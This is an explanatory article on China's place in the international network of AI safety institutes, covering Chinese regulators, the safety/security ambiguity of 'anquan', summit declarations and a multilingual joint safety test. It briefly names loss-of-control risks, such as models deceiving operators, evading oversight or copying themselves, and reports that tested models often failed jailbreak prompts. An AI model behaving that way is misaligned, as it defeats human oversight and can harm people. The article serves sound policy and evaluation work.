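# China and the international network of AI safety institutes: CNCERT, TC260 and the Bletchley Declaration

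## What a safety institute is, and who does what in China

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks that governments agreed at a British summit in November 2023. It is not among the ten initial members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"), which a smaller group of governments launched a year later to work on how to test advanced AI. In February 2025, a group of eight Chinese institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presented itself as China's counterpart. The official list of side events for that month's Paris AI summit described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

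"Equivalent" is a loose word here. The institutes in the Network differ considerably from one another, and in China a regulator, a standards committee, an emergency response centre and several ministries share much of the work that the institutes do in their own countries. Most of these Chinese bodies also have other duties.

### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI, especially those of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, identifies three features that the British, American and Japanese institutes share: they are technical bodies inside government, their mandate covers the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy at large,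 and they have no regulatory powers.

Testing is the core of the job. An evaluation, as the field uses the word, sets a model a range of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves where the stakes are high: whether it would make a cyberattack easier for a novice, for instance. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, ministers planned tests in four areas:

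- misuse, such as help with cybercrime, disinformation or chemical and biological weapons;
- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to privacy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or replicating without human help.

The same paper makes the case for a government doing this. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need very sensitive knowledge, which ministers argued only governments could provide.

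The institutes' other work supports the testing. They research how to evaluate models, since testers can easily underestimate what a model can do, and how to make models safer. They help to write standards, which in the United States and Japan are voluntary procedures. They also exchange findings with companies, other parts of their own government and institutes abroad. Britain has recently gone further on both standards and exchange. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami.

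None of these functions carries legal force in Britain or the United States. The British government wrote at the start that its institute is "not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would have no responsibility for release decisions. Information sharing was also to be voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the government machinery on both sides of the US-China talks, says the American institute can make recommendations but does not license models and cannot block their release. It sees models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI because those companies agreed to show them. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, does some of the work of a safety institute and also enforces the EU's AI Act, so it can request information from developers and impose sanctions on them.

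Britain's institute relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, and in the autumn of 2026 that access came into doubt. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The British institute also disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how long any such outcome will last. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said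 in the trade site ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the government's plans that month contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers.

### The British and American institutes, and their changing names

Britain built its institute as a new organisation out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) contrasts these figures with CnAISDA, which appeared to have no separate staff or budget.

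On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, maintained that the institute's work would not change. That is only partly right, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to test for. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the institute under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, which divided the science department's functions among other ministries.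 The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but gave it no new powers.

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singer and colleagues note that it kept many of its core functions, but the political setting had changed, and the Trump administration preferred to talk of opportunity. Its standing has been unsettled since. Asia Society recounts that the White House pushed out a new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026, and that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its evaluation reports while a new executive order took effect. Under that order, national security agencies lead a classified process, in coordination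 with CAISI, to judge how capable new models are at cyber operations. The order encourages developers, but does not require them, to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

The name CAISI, though still the more familiar one, may already be out of date. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story from the end of November, calls the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

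Canada, France and India, which set up institutes later, each gave the task to a group of existing organisations under a common mandate instead of founding an agency. So being a grouping does not by itself set China's CnAISDA apart. It is more useful to compare CnAISDA with the British and American institutes, which test models themselves. Attention to the gravest risks also declined as more countries set up institutes. Singer and colleagues observe that when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to keep under control.

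### The Chinese bodies

No Chinese body has both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and sees it in both countries, where the people who can test a model often cannot stop its release and the agencies with power over companies lack testers.

| Body | Its part in AI | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and algorithms; clears generative AI services through a filing system | The Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
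| TC260 (National Technical Committee 260) | Drafts cybersecurity standards, including those for AI | The national standards body; the CAC guides its main work on AI risk |
| CNCERT | National computer emergency response centre; technical support on AI risk | The CAC |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards | The State Council, China's cabinet |
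| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research and policy advice; evaluates AI models | MIIT |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | The State Council |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks | The State Council |

The first row shows the largest difference from Britain and the United States. A Chinese company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public must go through the CAC's filing and registration system, and the CAC requires security assessments from developers of large language models. It therefore has the legal power over release that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Its interests are also much wider. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, runs the general office of the party commission above it and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which links AI regulation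 closely to the control of information.

TC260 and CNCERT do technical work for the CAC, and together they issued China's most detailed official account of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 is formally part of the standards system, but in practice its work on AI closely follows the CAC.

CAICT, by contrast, is under the industry ministry, which is concerned with the sector's growth as much as its safety. The same division appears in the membership of CnAISDA, China's official counterpart to the safety institutes. The member list that DigiChina published includes CAICT and a second institute under the industry ministry, but not TC260 or CNCERT, the two technical bodies closest to the regulator.

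Foreign governments mostly meet the last two ministries in the table. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley, and another represented China at Paris in 2025. The foreign ministry speaks for China on general principles. According to Asia Society, it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the CAC or the industry ministry, and it relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other powerful agencies hardly appear abroad. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has growing influence over AI, and the police, the intelligence service and the army each have an interest in its security uses.

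Before CnAISDA existed, outsiders had to work out for themselves whom to approach. IAPS's 2024 survey, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, shortlisted five organisations by function: CAICT for evaluations, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, TC260 for standards, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an institute at Tsinghua for international cooperation. The list omits the CAC, which is reasonable because the search was modelled on institutes that are not regulators. But a foreign institute could talk to all five without speaking to the CAC, which decides which services may go on sale.

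### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The English terms overlap in writing on AI, but "AI safety" usually suggests keeping a system from doing harm, including unintended harm, while "AI security" suggests defence against an adversary, such as a hacker, a thief of model weights or a hostile state. A translator from Chinese has to choose between them, often with little in the sentence to guide the choice.

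The English version of CnAISDA's launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint alongside the Chinese, translates *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". One paragraph calls on governments to improve "AI safety, controllability, and reliability" and, a sentence later, proposes "international AI security research networks". An English reader could reasonably conclude that the document proposed one programme to make AI systems behave well and another to protect them from attack, and might wonder why the research network covers only the second. Translated as "AI safety research networks", the same proposal would sound like an invitation to the existing safety institutes.

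The same difficulty matters more in official documents. In July 2024 the party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in Singer and colleagues' translation. Some observers took it as a sign that the leadership was beginning to share the concerns of the safety institutes. If "safety" is translated as "security" instead, the goal could equally mean tighter state control over a sensitive technology. The surrounding text does not show which meaning was intended, because it groups AI with pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explainer pointed to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province, writing in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, did call for research on "frontier safety technology", which is closer to what a Western specialist would hope to find.

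The word *anquan* also has a longer history in Chinese policy than "AI safety" has in English. According to DigiChina, CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's international AI safety community formed. The word is also politically charged because Xi Jinping insists on balancing development with *anquan*.

Readers comparing Chinese and Western texts can wrongly assume that the same term refers to the same activity. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which serve mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. Translating the term as "safety evaluations" makes the rule look like a compulsory version of what UK AISI does by agreement, so Singer and colleagues write "safety/security" to leave both meanings open. The list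 of risks tested is a better guide to what an evaluation covers than its name. Translation into Chinese can also hide Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute, which drew attention in English as a shift of priorities, because *anquan* can be used in both names.

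## What China agreed to at Bletchley and at the summits that followed

The English text of the Bletchley Declaration uses the word "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity". It otherwise refers to safety, in roughly the institutes' sense, so the double meaning of *anquan* causes less trouble here than in Chinese policy documents. The diplomatic phrasing causes more trouble, because many of the declaration's verbs sound like promises but only a few commit a government to do anything.

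### What the governments affirmed, encouraged and resolved

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories "affirm" something five times. They affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They affirm the need to develop it safely and use it for good, and the urgency of addressing issues such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. They call it especially urgent to understand the risks of frontier AI. Finally, they affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. All five are statements of belief. The last comes closest to a rule, but it applies to developers, and the governments do not say what should happen to a developer that ignores it.

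The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration matters most for judging China's signature. It describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, plus some specialised systems with harmful abilities, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Substantial risks may arise, it says, from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does not do what its makers intended. The paragraph singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern, along with the possibility that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. China and the other signatories also agreed that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

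The signatories use the word "encourage" only once, when they ask "all relevant actors", in practice mostly developers, for "context-appropriate" openness about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. A company could publish very little and still claim to have met this request.

The word "resolve", which carries the governments' own undertakings, occurs four times. They resolve:

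- to work together through existing international forums and other initiatives, so that AI is human-centric, trustworthy, responsible and safe;
- to step up their cooperation on frontier AI and extend it to more countries, in order to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act";
- to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety";
- to keep up an inclusive global dialogue and continue research on frontier AI safety.

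The Bletchley Declaration sets out a two-point agenda. The governments will identify risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each will also develop its own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ" with national circumstances and laws. The governments make no resolution about the next summit and say only that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

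Without its qualifiers, the agenda comes to four undertakings: to work out together what the risks are, to make national policy and cooperate where it suits, to support a research network, and to keep meeting. The declaration does not set up an institute or use the word. It lists safety-testing tools as one part of national policy, so no government took on a duty to test models or to open its companies' models to foreign testers. The research network has no named members or admission rules, so signing gave China no right to join any body that might grow out of that clause. The governments also agreed that the network could include "plurilateral" cooperation, meaning cooperation within a limited group of countries. A group that excluded China would be hard to call a breach of that wording, though it would fit badly with the word "inclusive" in the same sentence.

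Some participants at Bletchley wanted to go much further. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Others suggested treating some models as dangerous until their developers prove them safe, or having governments test models early in training instead of only around their release. The participants left these ideas for later summits. The British hosts did not record which delegations favoured or opposed them.

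### Legal status and signatories

*Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (Axios, 2023) describes the agreement reached at the summit as "non-binding". The text of the declaration supports this, as it has no clause on ratification or entry into force, no body to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring it. Axios also counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies among the signatories, but the declaration's official list contains only governments. The companies took part in a separate plan on testing a day later.

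Twenty-eight countries and the European Union originally agreed to the declaration. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, as its technology minister, Judith Collins, announced in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The British government's page for the declaration still listed China, the United States and Britain when it was last updated on 13 February 2025, although the United States and Britain had declined to sign the final statement of the Paris summit two days earlier.

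### The invitation and the Chinese delegation

Britain had invited China to the AI safety summit by mid-September 2023, during a political row over an alleged Chinese spy in parliament. *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (Heren, 2023) reported that ministers intended to keep engaging with Beijing even though they accused its intelligence services of employing a parliamentary researcher.

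The loudest objection to inviting China came from Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Rishi Sunak's own party. In a letter to Sunak, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, on the trade site Telecoms.com, she wrote that Beijing regarded AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded him that similar concerns had led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. She also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", a line quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported on 26 October that critics had likened the government's stance to appeasement. The same day, Sunak conceded that he could not be 100% certain China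 would attend, although Beijing had accepted the invitation, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*.

Supporters of the invitation thought an agreement on frontier AI would mean little without one of the main countries developing it. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, argued in the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that no country could deal with the risks alone. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, took a middle position, arguing that the event could help Britain assert itself in AI governance but that this required a delicate approach to China.

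Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word is difficult to test, because the declaration contains so few commitments that a government could break. Her point about state control is stronger, given how much China's *anquan* evaluations serve political censorship. That would be a good reason for caution about joint testing standards, but a weaker one for excluding China from discussions of risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

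Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a Chinese delegation of academics to Bletchley, according to DigiChina, and spoke at the opening session. He said little about danger. Coulter, Sandle and James, of Reuters, quoted him as saying that all countries, large or small, have an equal right to build and use AI. He also called for AI technology to be made open source, so that anyone could use and adapt it. Summit participants were debating open models. Some thought they posed particular safety risks, while others valued them for innovation and transparency.

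Accounts of Wu's speech differ in emphasis. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK, stresses his readiness to manage the risks together with Western governments. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier, asked for a larger role for developing countries, and wanted governments to give development and security equal importance. It refers to strengthening "technology risk management and control" but mentions neither catastrophic harm nor the declaration, which is striking because the report came from Bletchley and was dated the day the governments agreed the declaration.

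### Who endorsed what, from Bletchley to New Delhi

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group took up testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States, the European Union and ten technology companies. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where the models would be used, and to work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, was not in the group and had no part in this practical work on testing.

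On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), which contained the plan for a network of institutes "among key partners". The statement is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, in which leaders backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

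A day later ministers adopted a second, broader text, which is more informative about China than the first because it was not confined to America's close partners. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing; Mexico and New Zealand are new. The British government noted that China had joined that day's discussions in person, with officials, academics and companies present. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

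The ministers went beyond the Bletchley wording in ways that could matter to a government deciding whether to sign. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they undertake to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They give two examples of abilities that could pose such risks:

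- meaningful help to non-state groups in obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons;
- evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission.

They also recognise an increasing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed on their territory, and plan to share evaluation datasets. The commitments are still soft, but much more specific than those in the Bletchley text.

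In a reversal, China signed the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that the count later rose to 64. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, of Reuters, reported that the American government gave no immediate reason for not signing, though Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). One British spokesperson said the statement offered too little on global governance, and another said Britain would sign only what served its national interest.

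The British complaint has some basis. The Paris statement is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and the digital divide. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They do not build on the Seoul texts or mention thresholds, although the ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. By signing, China commended the Seoul summit, whose main texts it had not endorsed.

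China, the United States and Britain were together again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where all three endorsed the declaration, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) and MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026), which both draw on official statements from the summit. The declaration had 88 endorsing countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

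| Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley plan on safety testing, November 2023 | Not listed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Not listed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Not listed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
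| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China endorsed the three texts in the table that set out general principles, but it is not listed for the three that deal with how to test models. "Not listed" means only that China's name is missing, which could be because it refused or because nobody asked. The British government gave no reason in its press release from Seoul.

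The New Delhi declaration seems to have required little of anyone. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all and the hope that humanity will share in AI's benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities across countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also called the agreement nonbinding and described the week as stronger on investment than on commitments.

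### How far the governments kept their resolutions

The countries at Bletchley kept their promise to go on meeting. Three summits followed in a little over two years, and China endorsed the final texts of two of them. The hosts at Bletchley had announced the French summit for the autumn of 2024, but it took place later. Cooperation also spread to more countries, if the number of signatories to a declaration is a fair measure. But safety took up less of the agenda as more countries joined. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended side events in Paris, reported that many Chinese participants noticed the change of tone towards development and innovation. Some expected the safety debate to subside until scientists had stronger evidence that AI posed an existential risk.

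It is almost impossible for a government to break the promise to adopt national policies, because each one decides for itself which policies suit its circumstances. Britain and the United States built institutes, while China made rules and standards and, in early 2025, included AI in its emergency planning. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes the emergency planning as a continuation of the party leadership's July 2024 decision to link AI safety with national security. That makes it hard to credit the planning to Bletchley, since the Chinese government might well have taken the same steps without signing the declaration.

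The commitment to an "internationally inclusive" research network has the poorest record. The British government had already tied this clause to its own new institute in its press release on the day of the declaration. The following year, governments set up a network of institutes, and all of its ten initial members except Kenya had been in the group that agreed the testing plan. Chinese critics can fairly say that the result is less inclusive than the wording China signed. The network's members can answer that the wording allowed for smaller groups and did not specify who had to be in them.

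### The International AI Safety Report

On 2 November 2023, governments at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as part of the shared scientific understanding they had promised. It later became the International AI Safety Report and is the declaration's main scientific product. China supported the report, but not the testing plan of the same day. The UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) lists China among the countries that agreed to the report, along with Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list.

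Britain supplied the secretariat and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair work on the report, which a group of academics would write. An Expert Advisory Panel would advise them, with representatives from the countries at the summit and other partner countries. China could therefore get a seat on the panel without having a safety institute or belonging to a network of them.

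The terms also made the report easy for governments with very different policies to support. It was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without producing new findings or making recommendations on policy or regulation. Nobody had to hand over a model, a test result or a dataset. Chinese and American officials could therefore both back the report without accepting any foreign view of how to regulate their own companies.

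An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit, meeting the promise to publish before the next summit. The ministers who signed the Seoul statement welcomed it, resolved to support further reports and looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. China had agreed to the original plan but did not sign the statement, so it did not join in that renewed support. The first full edition followed in 2025 and a second in 2026.

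This has produced more than anything else the governments resolved to do at Bletchley. The shared report still falls short of a shared understanding, though, because it records what a group of scientists can agree on and leaves each government free to draw its own conclusions or none. The Paris statement did not mention the report, but it reaffirmed a commitment to set up a separate scientific panel on AI under the United Nations, where China has a stronger position than in any group that grew out of the testing plan.

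### Two readings of China's signature

China's signature can be read as a sincere acceptance that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The declaration mentions such harm, as well as the risk of losing control of a system. According to DigiChina, interest in catastrophic risk had been slowly building before the summit among Chinese scholars close to the government. Some such scholars may have been in the delegation, since it consisted mainly of academics.

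Better evidence came later, from more senior officials. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for an obvious but neglected danger. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. The following month the government published a new national emergency plan that lists AI among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. At a study session three days later, the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, placed AI risks under public security. In the same months TC260 circulated plans for technical standards that cover loss of control. Concordia AI, which collected these examples, sees them as a move towards more concrete measures.

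These statements are worth taking seriously because Chinese leaders addressed most of them to their own officials, with no foreign audience to impress. But they are limited evidence about Bletchley. All of them date from more than a year after China signed the declaration. The emergency plan and the study session also use categories broad enough to include disinformation or a failure in a bank's software, and do not single out the kind of catastrophe the declaration describes. Ding's speech did have a foreign audience, and Concordia AI notes that the speech's warning about competition fits China's criticism of American export controls.

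The other reading is that China signed because it wanted a place in the discussion and signing required little of it. The evidence from 2023 is stronger for this reading. According to DigiChina, the Chinese government has said since 2017 that it means to take an active part in the global governance of AI. It launched its own governance initiative just before the summit and used the summit to promote it. Wu's quoted remarks focus on equal rights and access to technology, and Xinhua's report doesn't mention the declaration. Signing created no obligation that a Chinese ministry would have had to carry out.

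China's conduct at later summits partly fits this reading. It endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts but not the Seoul texts, which were more specific. It also sent its most senior representative to Paris, the summit with the least safety content. The science ministry had a vice minister there too, but Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the delegation as Xi Jinping's special representative. According to RTHK (2025), Zhang offered to work with other countries to safeguard security and share achievements in AI, in order to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy.

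That signing required little of China is weaker evidence than it seems that China did not believe in the risks, because signing required equally little of every government. Britain wanted a successful summit, and the United States also signed a text that obliged it to do nothing, but few people would conclude that neither government believed in the risks. The rank of China's delegation in Paris could reflect diplomatic ties with France as much as the summit's agenda.

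The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not endorse, is the closest thing to a test of whether its acceptance was sincere. The case for sincerity would be much stronger if China had endorsed the statement's thresholds for models that deceive their operators or replicate on their own. China's lack of a safety institute at the time does not explain its absence, because the ministers wrote of "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and several signatories had no institute either. Beijing may have objected to the thresholds, or to the statement's language on external evaluations or human rights law. Or the hosts may have drafted the text with others and presented it to the Chinese too late. Because the reason is unknown, Seoul seems to be only modest evidence for the second reading.

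The two motives can also coexist. One example is a December 2024 essay from a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay acknowledges that scientific innovation could trigger a catastrophe, and it also treats developing AI more slowly than other countries as a danger to national security. It calls for China to govern the technology early while keeping up with its rivals, and proposes an international institution for AI under the United Nations.

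## How the institute network works and why China is outside it

In the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU listed ways their institutes might work together: share information about models, track harms and safety incidents, exchange or jointly build tests and datasets, and encourage good security in research. The text published by the UK Government was a thin basis for an organisation, since it set no budget and no rules for joining. The Network has since done some of this work, but it still has no public rule on admission, so it is hard to say what China would have to do to join.

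### Ten members and no rule for joining

The US Commerce and State Departments launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, which houses the American institute, lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026.

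No single criterion explains membership. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement, and *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described them as potential members, but they take part only through the EU. Kenya had not signed but received an invitation anyway. Neither Kenya nor Australia had an institute when the network met in November 2024, according to Elmgren and Guest's article *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published that week. India announced an institute two months later and hosted the 2026 summit, but it is not a member.

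*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written before the San Francisco meeting, says that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions. They thought it "better conceptualized as a gathering" than as an entity. It had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes organised meetings and relayed information. The Network's announcements from San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026 mention no admission procedure, and nobody has joined since the launch, so there is no precedent for admitting a new member.

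The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries "in all regions of the world". Read literally, the last priority covers China, but all four include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which leave members free to decide whom they include and what they share.

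The Network met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In San Diego it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Measurement had been the Network's main joint activity from the start, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Its 2024 pilot test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covered general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, rather than the dangerous capabilities the British institute was founded to look for.

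### A joint test in ten languages

American, British and Singaporean experts led the pilot and found that small differences in method could change a model's results, which is a serious problem for a group that wants to compare tests across borders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a step-by-step account of the larger exercise that followed. The institutes wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a language model can be trusted to grade the answers.

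The institutes began with about 700 English prompts from three existing datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its own rules). The institutes then used people and software to translate the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and had native speakers check the results. Although they translated only part of the set for some languages, they produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

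Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and could not enable harm.

Singapore sent the answers to the other institutes with a marking guide. Each institute marked answers in one to three languages by hand, and where a person and the judge model disagreed, the person's verdict counted. Australia also repeated the Mandarin test, and Japan repeated the Japanese one. They used the same settings but ran the model in a slightly different hardware and software environment, to see whether the laboratory itself affected the outcome.

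On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, within about 10 to 15%, but English did worse than several others on privacy. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

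The judge model was a useful first filter but a poor substitute for human markers. Its verdicts differed from theirs in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. Often a model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge model had passed the answer because of the warning.

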